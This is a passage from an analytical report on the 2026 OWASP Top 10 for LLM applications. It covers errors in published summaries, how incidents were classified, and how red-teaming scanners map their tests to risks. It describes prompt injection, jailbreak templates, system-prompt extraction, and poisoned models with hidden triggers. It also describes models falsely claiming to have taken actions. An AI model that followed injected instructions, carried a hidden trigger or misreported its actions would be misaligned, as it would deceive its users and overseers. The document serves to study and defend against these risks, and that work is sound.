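Paraphrasing can also introduce errors. ReversingLabs, a software security company, writes that misinformation and unbounded consumption moved up to "the sixth and seventh spots", which reverses their positions if read in order. In the same article, it reports that Advait Patel, creator of the OWASP tool DockSec, cautioned against reading too much into the drop of embedding weaknesses, but his quoted words are about output handling. So are the additions the article describes, such as terminal escape sequences, which Invicti lists under Improper Output Handling. The mix-up matters a little because embedding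 weaknesses fell one place, while output handling fell five.

Many summaries got the order right. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists all ten entries in order, and HackerDNA has an accurate table of every move. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) correctly reports that eight entries moved and one changed its name. The incorrect summaries show one way a wrong code can reach a ticket or a form, but not how often that happens.

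### Which entry climbed furthest

Excessive Agency rose three places, from sixth to third, and Unbounded Consumption rose four, from tenth to sixth. Invicti nevertheless describes Excessive Agency as "up from #6; biggest climb on the list", three lines above its entry for Unbounded Consumption, "up from #10". Invicti later calls Excessive Agency's rise the biggest move on the list, which is also wrong, since Improper Output Handling fell five places. The newsletter whyaiman makes the same claim in *OWASP Top 10 LLM Security Risks 2026*, then reports in the next item that Unbounded Consumption climbed four spots.

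The error probably began as a fair opinion about importance. Companies are giving AI systems more tools and permissions, so the rise of Excessive Agency makes a better story than the rise of a category about computing bills. Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, said in OWASP's press release that expert judgment and the incident record agreed most clearly on this rise. HackerDNA calls it the most significant promotion in the list, which is a matter of judgment, but "biggest climb" turns a similar judgment into a false claim about how many places the category rose.

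The miscount does no harm to a reader who concludes only that agents need tighter permissions, but a security manager who gives extra money to the fastest-rising risk would pick the wrong one. Counting places is a poor way to set a budget even when the count is right, because a rank shows the order of the entries but not the distance between them. If four risks score 50, 51, 52 and 53 and a fifth scores 49, the fifth could climb four places by gaining five points, while a risk higher up might need 30 points to climb one. OWASP's ranking, which combines a community vote with incident data, could have the same problem.

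Published explanations of the moves also deserve some suspicion. Invicti and Patel say that Improper Output Handling fell because the entries above it became more urgent. HackerDNA says OWASP moved it because developers understand it well and can fix it directly. Cyber Security News says prompt injections and data disclosures now dominate the incident records, which is hard to reconcile with the low incident count for prompt injection. All four agree that the lower rank doesn't mean the flaw has become less dangerous, and Invicti notes that the entry's scope grew.

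### Old and invented editions

A reader can also start from the wrong list. In the summer of 2026, CrowdStrike, a large security company, still had a guide to the Top 10 with a heading for version 1.1, on a page that also advertised the company's 2026 threat report. The guide was nearly three years behind, but it gave the version number, so readers who knew about later editions could tell which list it was using.

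An old list labelled with a new year is harder to spot. SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions [2026]* explains the 2025 list. It also counts Excessive Agency among the new entries of 2025, although OWASP had listed that risk in 2023 as LLM08. Agentic AI Secured's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) mapped to tools* likewise used the 2025 codes, with Excessive Agency at LLM06. When the page first appeared, before August 2026, its title was premature but its codes matched OWASP's current list. Once OWASP released a 2026 edition, the title and the codes contradicted each other, even though nobody had edited the page.

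A source can also label the edition correctly but describe an older one. TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025), a catalogue entry, gives the edition as 2025 and its release date as 17 November 2024, but its summary uses two names from the 2023 edition, insecure output handling and model denial of service. A reader who checked only the label would miss the error.

Infosec QA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* described an edition that did not yet exist. The page was online by March 2026, about five months before the release, with a table comparing "2025" and "2026". The 2025 column contains the 2023 list. The 2026 column keeps the first six entries of that list and then takes names from the real 2025 edition. According to the table, OWASP had renamed Insecure Plugin Design as Excessive Agency, and Excessive Agency as Unbounded Consumption. Of the table's 2026 entries from LLM01 to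 LLM09, only Prompt Injection at LLM01 and, by chance, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses at LLM09 match what OWASP later published.

Such a table would do the most harm to someone updating old records. Anyone who followed it would relabel their Excessive Agency findings as Unbounded Consumption, and would think they had been careful because they had checked a comparison of editions.

Yaabot, a technology site, had an "OWASP AI Top 10 Risks (2026)" online by May. It lists Excessive Agency fourth and Tool Misuse fifth. No edition of OWASP's LLM list ranks Excessive Agency fourth or has an entry called Tool Misuse.

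Some of this confusion may come from an honest mistake. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* explains that OWASP published the first edition of its separate Top 10 for AI agents on 9 December 2025 and dated it 2026. So for eight months there was an OWASP AI list dated 2026, and a writer could easily have assumed that the LLM list had a 2026 edition too. None of these pages contains direct evidence of that mistake, and their writers may instead have added the coming year to the title to attract search traffic, which is a common practice.

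These pages vary in importance, from those of a major security company to sites that few buyers will ever see. This section includes them because they contain errors, so they can't be used to estimate the share of guides that are wrong. That would take a random sample of pages, tickets or questionnaires, with someone checking each code against the edition its author used.

### Years, names and permanent codes

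OWASP addressed this problem by adding the year to its codes. Version 1.1 used bare codes such as LLM06, while the 2025 edition uses codes such as LLM06:2025. AI Era's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* links LLM06:2025, LLM08:2025 and other codes to the parts of a maturity model for agent security. Because these codes include the year, the links remained correct when the 2026 edition came out, whereas bare codes would have needed an update.

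The year in a code like LLM03:2026 helps only if people keep it, and they tend to drop it in ordinary prose. HackerDNA includes the year in its entry headings, but its advice to testers calls a read-only feature with write credentials "an LLM03 finding", which is correct for the 2026 list. A tester who copied that phrase into a report could lead a client using the 2025 list to investigate its suppliers, when the fix is to change one account's permissions.

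The year in a code can also be ambiguous. OWASP's page for the 2025 list calls the previous edition "2023-24" in one place and "2024" in another, although version 1.1 of that edition is from October 2023. The 2025 edition came out in November 2024. "LLM06:2024" could therefore mean Sensitive Information Disclosure, if the writer followed OWASP's label for the old list, or Excessive Agency, if the writer used the new list in the month after its release and put the current year.

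Writing the risk's name beside its code takes little effort and usually identifies the edition. Only two pairings of code and name appear in more than one of the three editions, LLM01 with Prompt Injection and LLM02 with Sensitive Information Disclosure. RAND printed "LLM08: Excessive Agency" without a year, but that pairing can only be from 2023. A pairing that fits no edition, such as Cyber Security News' LLM06 for output handling, is a copying error. Software could quickly check every tag in a database against the 27 valid pairings, provided the tags include the names.

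Users of old records need a concordance, a table that gives each risk's code in every edition. OWASP's 2026 document has a chart of the changes since 2025, which Infosecurity Magazine reproduced, but users must first convert 2023 codes to 2025 codes. Some conversions are simple enough to automate. Excessive Agency, for example, was LLM08 in 2023, LLM06 in 2025 and LLM03 in 2026.

Other entries need a person to reclassify their old findings. In 2023, OWASP described Insecure Plugin Design as insecure inputs and weak access control in the plugins a model can call. The 2025 list has no entry with that name. SecureLayer7 reports that OWASP merged it into existing categories, so someone would have to read each old finding to decide where it belongs. Weak access control might go under Excessive Agency, while a plugin that runs whatever text the model sends it might fit better under Improper Output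 Handling.

Passes are harder to carry over between editions than failures. If a chatbot revealed its system prompt in a 2025 test, that finding still counts under the wider 2026 category, Hidden Context Exposure. But a chatbot that kept its prompt secret hasn't passed the 2026 category, because nobody tried to extract the rest of its hidden context. Updating the code on the old result and still marking it as a pass would overstate what the test found.

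Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 edition has a single appendix that maps the ten risks to nine outside frameworks and records which version of each framework it used. Recording the versions keeps the references from going out of date unnoticed when another body revises its list. It doesn't help a company whose own records contain codes from OWASP's earlier editions without the edition year.

The most thorough remedy would be for OWASP to stop using a risk's rank as its code. It could give Excessive Agency a permanent code and publish the ranking separately. MITRE's weakness catalogue already works this way. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in a visitor's browser, is CWE-79 whether MITRE's yearly ranking of dangerous weaknesses puts it first or tenth. Individual software flaws also have permanent numbers, such as CVE-2025-64513, which HackerDNA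 cites for a flaw in the database Milvus.

Permanent codes would have limited the damage from the miscopied table. The risks would still have appeared in the wrong order, but each would probably have kept its correct code, because a writer who moves a row usually moves the code with it. In exchange, OWASP would lose codes that double as ranks, which are easy to remember and show beginners where to start. It would also have to decide what happens when risks merge. When it combined Model Denial of Service with Model Theft, for example, it could have kept one of the old codes and stretched its meaning, or retired both and left every existing reference pointing to a closed entry. Definitions can also change while their codes stay the same, as LLM01 shows, so an old finding would still need the date of the definition the tester used.

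## Incident records sorted into risk categories

A risk can have a clear definition and a stable code but rarely cause harm. OWASP ranked the risks in its first two LLM lists using only practitioners' judgment. For the 2026 edition, it also collected records of real failures and used them in the ranking. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project made its first list, and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to factor into the decision.

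### A vote combined with a count

The project gathered 7,714 incidents from public databases of software vulnerabilities and from a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a category. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote made up three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders wanted to keep one noisy year of data from overriding the vote, while still letting the data move an entry when the two differed sharply.

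The table below shows how this could work for five risks. All the numbers are invented, and both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score (75% vote, 25% incidents) | Rank in the vote | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 72.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 67.5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 20 | 38.75 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 37.5 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 30 | 90 | 45 | 5 | 3 |

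Risk E moves up from last place to third because it has by far the most incidents. Risk A has the fewest but stays first. With these weights, a risk that trails another in the vote can overtake it only if its lead on incidents is more than three times the gap in the vote. Since the scale stops at 100, no number of incidents can make up a gap in the vote of more than about 33 points.

The ranking depends on the scoring method as well as the weights. If the same five risks received points by rank instead, from five for first place to one for last, A and B would tie for first with 4.0 and E would stay last with 2.0. ReversingLabs and Invicti report OWASP's weights but not how OWASP turned votes and incidents into scores, so an outsider can't recalculate the ranking from their accounts.

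### Prompt Injection and Misinformation

Practitioners voted Prompt Injection first, but it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked categories only by number of incidents. This implies that OWASP compared more than ten categories, because with only ten, even the rarest would have made the list. The number of incidents in each category would then depend partly on how finely OWASP divided the incidents.

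Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, which Invicti calls the widest gap in the list. It finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary from a security vendor, attributes this rise to the incident data. That may be right, but the two-place rise is a change between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Measuring the effect of the incident data would require comparing Misinformation's rank in the 2026 vote with its final rank, and "near the bottom" is too vague for that.

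Incidents do not explain every large change in rank. Mend.io attributes the four-place rise of Unbounded Consumption to the practitioners' votes. The vote and the data matched closely for Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency.

The vote and the incident records can disagree without either being wrong. Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote captures what practitioners worry about, whereas the incidents capture what has caused harm. A security manager might reasonably worry more about one stolen mailbox than about fifty wrong answers that each waste an hour. The published results cover how often each kind of failure appears, and a frequent failure can cost little, so they don't support Mend.io's conclusion that "the most expensive failures are the ones with no attacker in them".

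Still, the gap is a useful warning that security teams could easily underrate failures that need no attacker, because they mostly look for attackers. OWASP also deserves credit for publishing the disagreements rather than only the final ranking.

### The "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to security teams' hard work against it. According to Invicti, OWASP calls this a "defense effect". The reasoning is sound in principle. Measles is rare in a well-vaccinated country because people are vaccinated, so its rarity doesn't show that it is harmless or that vaccination can stop.

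A risk that attackers seldom try to exploit could produce as many recorded incidents as one they often try to exploit. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the share of successes that someone reports. Suppose attackers try prompt injection 100,000 times, defences stop all but 0.1% of the attempts, and victims report one success in ten. The database gains ten incidents. If attackers try only 1,000 times but succeed 10% of the time, and victims report the same share, the database also gains ten incidents.

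Logs of blocked attacks would help tell the two situations apart by showing how often attackers try. Researchers could also compare similar products with and without a particular defence, or count successful attacks on one product before and after its developer added the defence. If defences are preventing incidents, attacks should succeed more often where defences are weak. ReversingLabs, Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine mention neither blocked attacks nor the defences each affected system had in their accounts of OWASP's data.

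Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* comes closer to what is needed. For each incident involving an AI agent, it records whether a safeguard existed, whether it held, and whether the incident harmed a real party. But it covers only disclosed events, and companies have little reason to disclose attacks they blocked.

The same gap affects OWASP's main advice for 2026, which is to limit the damage a fooled model can do. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders wrote that they could now support this advice with evidence. The advice is sensible, but a collection of failures can't show that limits work without a comparison to systems that had such limits and came to no harm.

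Some experts who discuss the new list also doubt that the defences are strong. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Invicti, which accepts that defences lower the count, describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route. If so, defences can't explain a low count for that route. A narrower explanation that avoids this problem is that developers may have restricted what a compromised model can do, so that many injections succeed but cause nothing worth reporting.

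Attention to a risk can also raise the number of recorded cases. Vulnerability databases list flaws that someone has found, whether or not an attacker ever used them. If hundreds of researchers are looking for prompt injection, they will probably find more of it.

The defense effect is therefore plausible but untested, and people could use it to explain away almost any low count. If a high count is taken as evidence that a risk is serious, and a low count as evidence that people are defending well against it, then no count could lower a risk's rank. OWASP's decision to keep Prompt Injection first rests mainly on the vote, which may well be right.

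Some summaries treat the low count as evidence of a decline. Citadelo, a security testing firm, says exploitation of prompt injection in production is "getting increasingly rare". Showing a decline would take comparable counts from at least two periods, not a single low count.

### Accuracy of the classifiers

The prompt injection count may also be low because the classifiers missed some cases. OWASP's announcement and its download page for the 2026 edition give no accuracy figures for the classifiers. Neither do the accounts by ReversingLabs, Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine.

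Accuracy matters most for small categories. Suppose 200 of the 6,639 incidents involved prompt injection, and the classifier correctly labelled 70% of them, or 140. If it also wrongly applied the label to 2% of the other 6,439 incidents, it would add 129 false cases. The category would then contain 269 incidents, about a third more than the true number, and nearly half of them would be mislabelled. These error rates are invented, but both are plausible for software that sorts short and often vague reports.

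Leaving out the 1,075 records without enough detail could also skew the category counts. This would do little harm if those records were spread evenly across the categories, but if reporters tend to describe one kind of failure vaguely, its count would be too low.

MIT is more open about a similar system. Its incident tracker uses an LLM to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. MIT discloses this beside the results and notes that the database relies on submissions from the public and from experts. OWASP could go further by having people label a random sample of its incidents and publishing how often the classifiers' labels matched theirs.

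### One hundred advisories labelled by hand

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, did label incidents by hand, though on a much smaller scale. They studied security advisories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each advisory describes a software flaw and lists the affected versions. Searching for keywords such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", they found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026.

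Software can match a keyword without having much to do with LLMs, and GitHub's advisories have no field showing whether it does. The researchers therefore reviewed all 133 affected packages (software that other developers build into their own). They judged 33 of the packages, covering 35 advisories, to be unrelated to LLMs. Those advisories made up 12% of the matches, which suggests how many irrelevant records a keyword search can add to such a collection.

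They then drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260 advisories. Two of the researchers independently assigned each advisory to one or more categories in OWASP's 2025 list, or to "miscellaneous" if none fitted. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. A second measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.95. It is usually higher than kappa when most categories are rare, as they were here. Both figures are good, but they show only that the two researchers applied the categories consistently, not that they applied them correctly. The two then settled their differences by discussion.

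The table gives the results. The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 of the advisories had several labels.

| OWASP category (2025) | Advisories out of 100 | Category it most often appeared with |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 | Excessive Agency (12) |
| Excessive Agency | 20 | Supply Chain (12) |
| Prompt Injection | 18 | Improper Output Handling, Excessive Agency (10 each) |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 | Supply Chain (8) |
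| Unbounded Consumption | 17 | Sensitive Information Disclosure, Data and Model Poisoning (2 each) |
| Improper Output Handling | 12 | Prompt Injection (10) |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 | Supply Chain, Unbounded Consumption (2 each) |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 | none |
| System Prompt Leakage | 0 | none |
| Misinformation | 0 | none |

Supply Chain's lead is far too large to be due to sampling error. The order of the next four categories is much less certain because each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Even a category with no cases in a sample of this size could account for about 2% of the 260 advisories.

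The totals also imply that at least eight advisories fitted none of OWASP's ten risks. The ten categories received 136 labels. Of the 37 advisories with several labels, at least seven had three or more, so the 37 had at least 81 labels in total. That leaves at most 55 for the 63 advisories with a single label, so at least eight of those must have been labelled miscellaneous.

Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding mistake specific to LLMs. The most common weaknesses were old ones, such as software that runs an attacker's text as code or a command. In one advisory, an attacker's prompt influenced the instructions a model sent to a tool, the software failed to check them, and the tool executed them. This case falls under Prompt Injection, Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency at once. The advisory's standard weakness code would describe the programming flaw but not show that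 a model was involved.

Such chains affect the counts. At least 12 of the 18 prompt injection advisories were also labelled Improper Output Handling or Excessive Agency. If the researchers had allowed only one label per advisory and chosen the last stage of each chain, the count for Prompt Injection would have dropped to six or fewer. ReversingLabs and Invicti do not report whether OWASP's classifiers could give an incident several labels. If they could give only one, prompt injection could have missed the top ten even if defences had done nothing to reduce it.

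### Software flaws and reported harms

The two studies reached opposite results on the risks where OWASP's vote and incident data disagreed most. Misinformation ranked near the top in OWASP's incident data but did not appear in the GitHub sample. Prompt Injection ranked outside the top ten in OWASP's incident data but third in the GitHub sample.

The difference in sources could explain much of this. OWASP included a database of harms involving AI, but Shifat and colleagues used only software advisories. A developer publishes an advisory about a flaw in particular versions of a package, usually with a new version that fixes it. A chatbot that invents a court case has no faulty version to replace, so nobody would normally write an advisory about it. But if a lawyer cites the invented case in court, the incident might well end up in a harm database. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that their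 zeros for Misinformation and System Prompt Leakage may reflect what people report rather than an absence of those risks.

The choice of source probably also raises the share of records in the Supply Chain category. Every advisory in the sample concerned a package that other developers can build into their products, and a flaw in such a package is a supply chain problem for them. The share would probably be smaller in a study of hosted chatbots.

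The mix of sources can decide the ranking. Suppose, as an invented example, that 18% of software advisories involve prompt injection and none involve misinformation, while 2% of harm reports involve prompt injection and 40% involve misinformation. A collection of 900 advisories and 100 harm reports would contain 164 cases of prompt injection and 40 of misinformation. With 500 of each, it would contain 100 cases of prompt injection and 200 of misinformation. Misinformation overtakes prompt injection once harm reports make up about a third of the collection, even though neither risk has become more or less common. OWASP could address this by publishing a separate ranking for each source.

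The GitHub results also count somewhat against the defence effect. If defences kept prompt injection out of public databases, it should be scarce in GitHub's database too, but it appeared in 18% of the sample. This evidence isn't decisive, because developers of open-source packages may defend them less thoroughly than companies defend their own products, and an advisory doesn't show that anyone carried out an attack. The studies also differed in their search methods, labelling rules and editions of the OWASP list, so the choice of source may not be the only reason their results differ.

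Some vendors don't mention that the 7,714 incidents came partly from the harm database. Invicti says they came from public vulnerability databases, and CyberSaint calls them "LLM-related security incidents". A reader of either summary could conclude that misinformation is one of the most common entries in vulnerability databases, but the GitHub sample doesn't support that. Mend.io and ReversingLabs mention both kinds of source.

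How a dataset defines an incident can matter as much as where its records come from. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset that a GitHub user maintains, tags its entries with OWASP's 2025 codes. The maintainer's release notice gives a total of 7,725 entries, close to OWASP's 7,714, but nothing else suggests that OWASP used the dataset. The dataset combines harm databases, vulnerability databases, company blogs and academic papers. An entry can be a real attack, a software flaw or an attack that researchers only demonstrated. The maintainer excludes cases of bias or unfairness unless they involve a security failure. These rules favour risks that security researchers like to demonstrate, such as prompt injection.

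The dataset also includes an entry for every attack type in NVIDIA's scanner garak and for every red-team plugin and strategy in Promptfoo. A vendor could therefore add an "incident" to an OWASP category by writing a new test for it, even if nothing had gone wrong. Ranking risks by counting these entries would partly measure how many tests vendors had written, and vendors often use OWASP's list to choose their tests.

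## Inside the test tools: what a claim to cover all ten risks means

A vendor that takes its tests from OWASP's list can easily advertise that it covers every risk on it. PromptArmor, which assesses other firms' AI suppliers, advertises "10 / 10 OWASP categories covered" on its page *owasp top 10 for llm*. For the Unbounded Consumption category, this means that PromptArmor assesses a supplier's rate limits, quotas and policies. When a scanner's maker makes a similar claim, it usually means that each category has at least one test. A buyer can't tell from either claim how much of a risk the vendor examines, but several vendors publish their tests for each category, which are far more informative.

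### How a test gets its category

Promptfoo sorts its tests into plugins, each generating hostile prompts aimed at one weakness. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 of them. A "strategy" then changes how the scanner sends the prompts, for example by wrapping them in a known jailbreak. A grader scores the replies. A preset is a named bundle of plugins: "owasp:llm" selects the bundles for all ten risks, while "owasp:llm:06" selects only the sixth. Promptfoo has similar presets for MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act and other frameworks, so one plugin can count towards several of them.

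The plugin catalogue uses its own headings, which don't always match OWASP's. It lists Excessive Agency under "Brand", alongside endorsing competitors and making political statements, and describes it as a model taking too much initiative or misunderstanding its capabilities.

NVIDIA's garak uses tags instead. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *garak* that the tool's probes send prompts to a system and its detectors examine the replies. The code of each probe includes a list of tags, according to the *garak* documentation from AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities. A developer can therefore add a test to a category by editing one line. The tool now has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, and users can run them by tag or group them by framework in the results.

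The choice of framework affects how bad the results look. Derczynski and colleagues warn that different frameworks concentrate failures in different categories, and advise users to choose a framework that suits the system. If a chatbot fails six probes, one framework might group all six into a single alarming category, while another might spread them across three that each look mild.

### Promptfoo's mapping, category by category

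On 8 September 2026, Promptfoo's guide to the OWASP list still listed the 2025 edition as current. Respan dates the 2026 edition to 3 August, so the guide was only five weeks behind. The bigger problem is that Promptfoo's preset names, such as "owasp:llm:06", don't include the year. If Promptfoo renumbers its presets to match the new edition, a customer with that name in their saved settings will switch from testing for Excessive Agency to testing for Unbounded Consumption.

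The table below compares the guide's tests with OWASP's risks. The last column is a judgment. A tester who also followed the guide's written advice would cover more than its sample settings do.

| Risk (2025) | Tests in Promptfoo's guide | What they exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Hostile prompts sent through jailbreak templates | The risk, for attacks that a user types |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Attempts to extract personal data | The risk, for personal data |
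| Supply Chain | Comparison of model versions; scan of model files | Part of the risk, mainly through the file scan |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Harmful content, overreliance, hallucination | A substitute |
| Improper Output Handling | Request for web code, with a check for scripts | Mostly a substitute |
| Excessive Agency | Claims of impossible actions, overreliance, imitation, hijacking, access control | Part of the risk |
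| System Prompt Leakage | Attempts to extract the prompt | The risk |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Access control, injected text, planted documents | The risk, for document retrieval |
| Misinformation | Requests based on falsehoods; questions with known answers | Part of the risk |
| Unbounded Consumption | Requests for endless repetition; repeated requests | Part of the risk |

The poisoned email from earlier would count as indirect prompt injection. The guide defines this under Prompt Injection but puts the test for it under Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, so a tester who ran only the sample settings for Prompt Injection would miss it. To run the indirect test, a tester also has to specify which part of the prompt contains untrusted text. In Promptfoo's example, that part is the user's name in the instructions for a travel chatbot.

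For Sensitive Information Disclosure, Promptfoo repeats OWASP's list of secrets, which includes health records, passwords and legal documents, but its ready-made tests focus mainly on personal data. The guide explains how customers can write their own tests for the rest, such as one that tries to trick an online shop's chatbot into disclosing sales figures. Many customers will probably run only the ready-made tests.

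The sample test for Improper Output Handling asks for a piece of web code and fails the system if the reply contains a script tag, which marks code for a browser to run. But OWASP defines the risk as an application passing on output without checking it. A coding assistant can safely write scripts if the application displays them as plain text. Another model might avoid script tags but put the same malicious code in an image tag, which an application that doesn't check output would still run. The guide also recommends verifying that the application cleans up the output, which would test the actual risk.

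The test for System Prompt Leakage is much better, because the tester gives Promptfoo the real system prompt and the grader can compare the replies with it. Promptfoo's catalogue also has a plugin that checks whether a system reveals its list of tools. That plugin would suit the wider 2026 category, but the guide doesn't use it here.

Promptfoo's hallucination plugin sends requests based on false premises and checks whether the model goes along with them. A shop's chatbot could reject every such request and still misstate the shop's refund policy to an ordinary customer. To test specific facts, Promptfoo recommends a separate set of questions with known answers, which only the shop can write.

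One test for Unbounded Consumption asks the model to repeat the word "company" forever, and the model passes if its reply is shorter than 1,000 characters. That checks for a limit on the length of one reply, but not for a spending cap. The guide also uses a plugin called divergent repetition, which it says can identify excessive output and runaway costs, but Promptfoo's catalogue describes it as a test of whether a model reveals its training data. If the grader follows the catalogue, a model that repeated a word for fifty pages would pass as long as it revealed no training data, however much the output cost.

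### A tutorial with its own pairings

*Red Team Frameworks and Plugins*, a third-party tutorial on the programmers' site dev.to, maps OWASP's risks to Promptfoo's plugins differently. It pairs Training Data Poisoning with tests for hallucination and misinformation, and Model Denial of Service with tests for excessive agency and unsafe practices. Neither set of tests checks for its paired risk directly, and readers could easily blame Promptfoo for both pairings.

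Promptfoo shares responsibility for the first pairing. Its own guide uses the hallucination plugin for poisoning, so the tutorial's writer may have copied it. The second pairing is not in the guide, which uses repetition and rate-limit tests for the equivalent 2025 category. That pairing seems to be the tutorial's own, although an older version of Promptfoo's mapping could have included it.

The second pairing makes some sense, because an agent that keeps calling tools can run up a large bill. The tutorial lists infinite loops and "tool-call amplification" among the evidence that the tests should produce. But the excessive agency plugin mainly tests for false claims of having acted, which a chatbot can make in one short sentence at little cost.

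The tutorial also uses the excessive agency plugin for Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, Insecure Plugin Design and Excessive Agency itself, so one plugin helps to fill four of the ten rows. Most of its headings come from the 2023 list, but LLM10 is "Model Bias", which has not appeared in any edition of OWASP's list. LLM02 is "Data Leakage", even though Sensitive Information Disclosure is already LLM06. The table leaves out Insecure Output Handling and Model Theft, but it looks complete because it has ten rows with a plugin in each.

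### Tags and tests in garak and DeepEval

NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, the documentation for a testing service that uses garak, has a table of tags from spring 2026. The table lists probes for seven of the ten OWASP codes and none for LLM03, LLM07 or LLM08. The tags have no year, but most fit the 2023 list. For example, LLM05 includes a probe that lists a model's files, which fits Supply Chain, and LLM06 includes attempts to make a model recite its training data, which fits Sensitive Information Disclosure.

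The untested risks on the 2023 list are Training Data Poisoning, Insecure Plugin Design and Excessive Agency. Someone reading the tags against the 2025 list would think the untested risks were Supply Chain, System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. They would also mistake garak's test that asks a model to complete passages from Harry Potter for a test of Excessive Agency.

Even with the right edition, some of the tags are hard to justify. LLM10 was Model Theft in 2023, but 18 of the 21 probes with that tag test whether a model leaks or recites training data. The other three test whether it can be drawn into particular topics, such as controversial ones. Succeeding at any of these would not give an attacker a copy of the model. Those 18 probes also have the LLM06 tag, so a failure on any one of them counts against two categories.

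NVIDIA's default settings keep only two of the eight LLM05 probes and leave out the one that lists the model's files. Both remaining probes try to make the model print control codes that can interfere with a computer terminal. This fits Improper Output Handling, which was LLM05 in 2025 and, under a slightly different name, LLM02 in 2023, but it has nothing to do with the supply chain. Both probes are tagged LLM05 and LLM02, so garak's developers may have mixed the two editions. The default run sends about 79,070 requests, and none of them checks where the model came from.

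NVIDIA doesn't claim that garak covers all ten risks. The current version has probes that aren't in the spring table, including one for agents and one for extracting system prompts, so its tags may now fill some of the gaps.

A wrong code can also end up in a page's title. Giskard, another maker of AI testing tools, called one page *Data Privacy & Exfiltration (OWASP LLM 05)*. Its tests look for leaks of personal data and of secrets from other users' sessions, but no edition of the OWASP list has used LLM05 for disclosure. A newer version, *Data Privacy Exfiltration*, drops the code from the title but still cites LLM05, along with Sensitive Information Disclosure.

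Confident AI makes the testing tool DeepEval. Its older guide, *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, follows the 2025 list and gives tests for six of the ten risks. According to the guide, DeepEval doesn't directly detect flaws in supply chain components, such as outdated packages. The guide defines Improper Output Handling, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses and Unbounded Consumption but gives no tests for them. For poisoning, DeepEval tests for bias, toxicity, illegal activity, graphic content and threats to personal safety. Promptfoo's poisoning tests are different, but both companies look for bad output in general and treat it as a possible sign of poisoning.

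Confident AI now has a dedicated attack-testing tool, DeepTeam. In August 2026 its OWASP preset still used the 2025 list. According to Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, the preset automatically matches each category "to the right vulnerabilities and attacks". Users don't have to describe the system they are testing, on the grounds that malicious users won't either. This is a reasonable way to imitate an outside attacker, but it works badly for poisoning, because an attacker who has poisoned a model knows how to trigger the planted behavior and the tester doesn't.

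### Why conversation can't settle Supply Chain or Poisoning

OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* concerns the integrity of training data, models and the platforms they run on, including models and data from third parties. If someone replaced a model file with a tampered copy between download and installation, the chatbot might answer every test question as before. An engineer could catch the swap in seconds by comparing the file's digital signature with the publisher's, a check that questioning the chatbot cannot replace.

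OWASP's 2023 supply chain entry, *LLM05*, recommends keeping an inventory of software components, signing models and code, and testing supplied models and data for signs of tampering. These steps all require files or records that a buyer with only a chat window can't access.

Poisoning is even harder to test for. OWASP's *AI security testing* describes it as manipulation of the data, the model or the supply chain during training. A careful attacker would make the model behave normally until someone enters a particular trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. Even if each of the 79,070 requests in garak's default run contained 100 different three-word sequences, the run would try fewer than eight million of them, or less than one in 100,000. Real triggers may be easier to guess than random words, but an attacker can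 choose one that is hard to guess.

A model that nobody has poisoned can also fail a hallucination test, since clean models make things up too. Passing or failing is therefore only weak evidence of whether a model was poisoned. The test would catch a crude attack that made a model abusive or wrong on all kinds of prompts. It is more useful if the tester can run the same prompts on an earlier version they trust, as Promptfoo recommends for supply chain testing, because a sudden change at least gives them something to investigate.

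Even with access to the model's files, a scanner can miss poisoning. LLMSecTest, an early-stage open-source scanner with German government funding, tests for poisoning by reading saved model files in Python's "pickle" format. Such a file can contain instructions that run on the user's computer when it is opened, so the check is valuable. But a file without such instructions could still contain a model that learned a hidden trigger from its training data. Promptfoo recommends a similar file scan under Supply Chain, which is arguably the better category for it.

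### What each category requires

With only an application's web address, LLMSecTest can test for four of the 2026 risks: Prompt Injection, Unbounded Consumption, Misinformation and Improper Output Handling. The other six stay blank until the tester supplies other inputs. The table lists the main inputs and examples of what the tool would still miss. LLMSecTest documents the gaps for Excessive Agency and Hidden Context Exposure. The others are inferences from its test descriptions.

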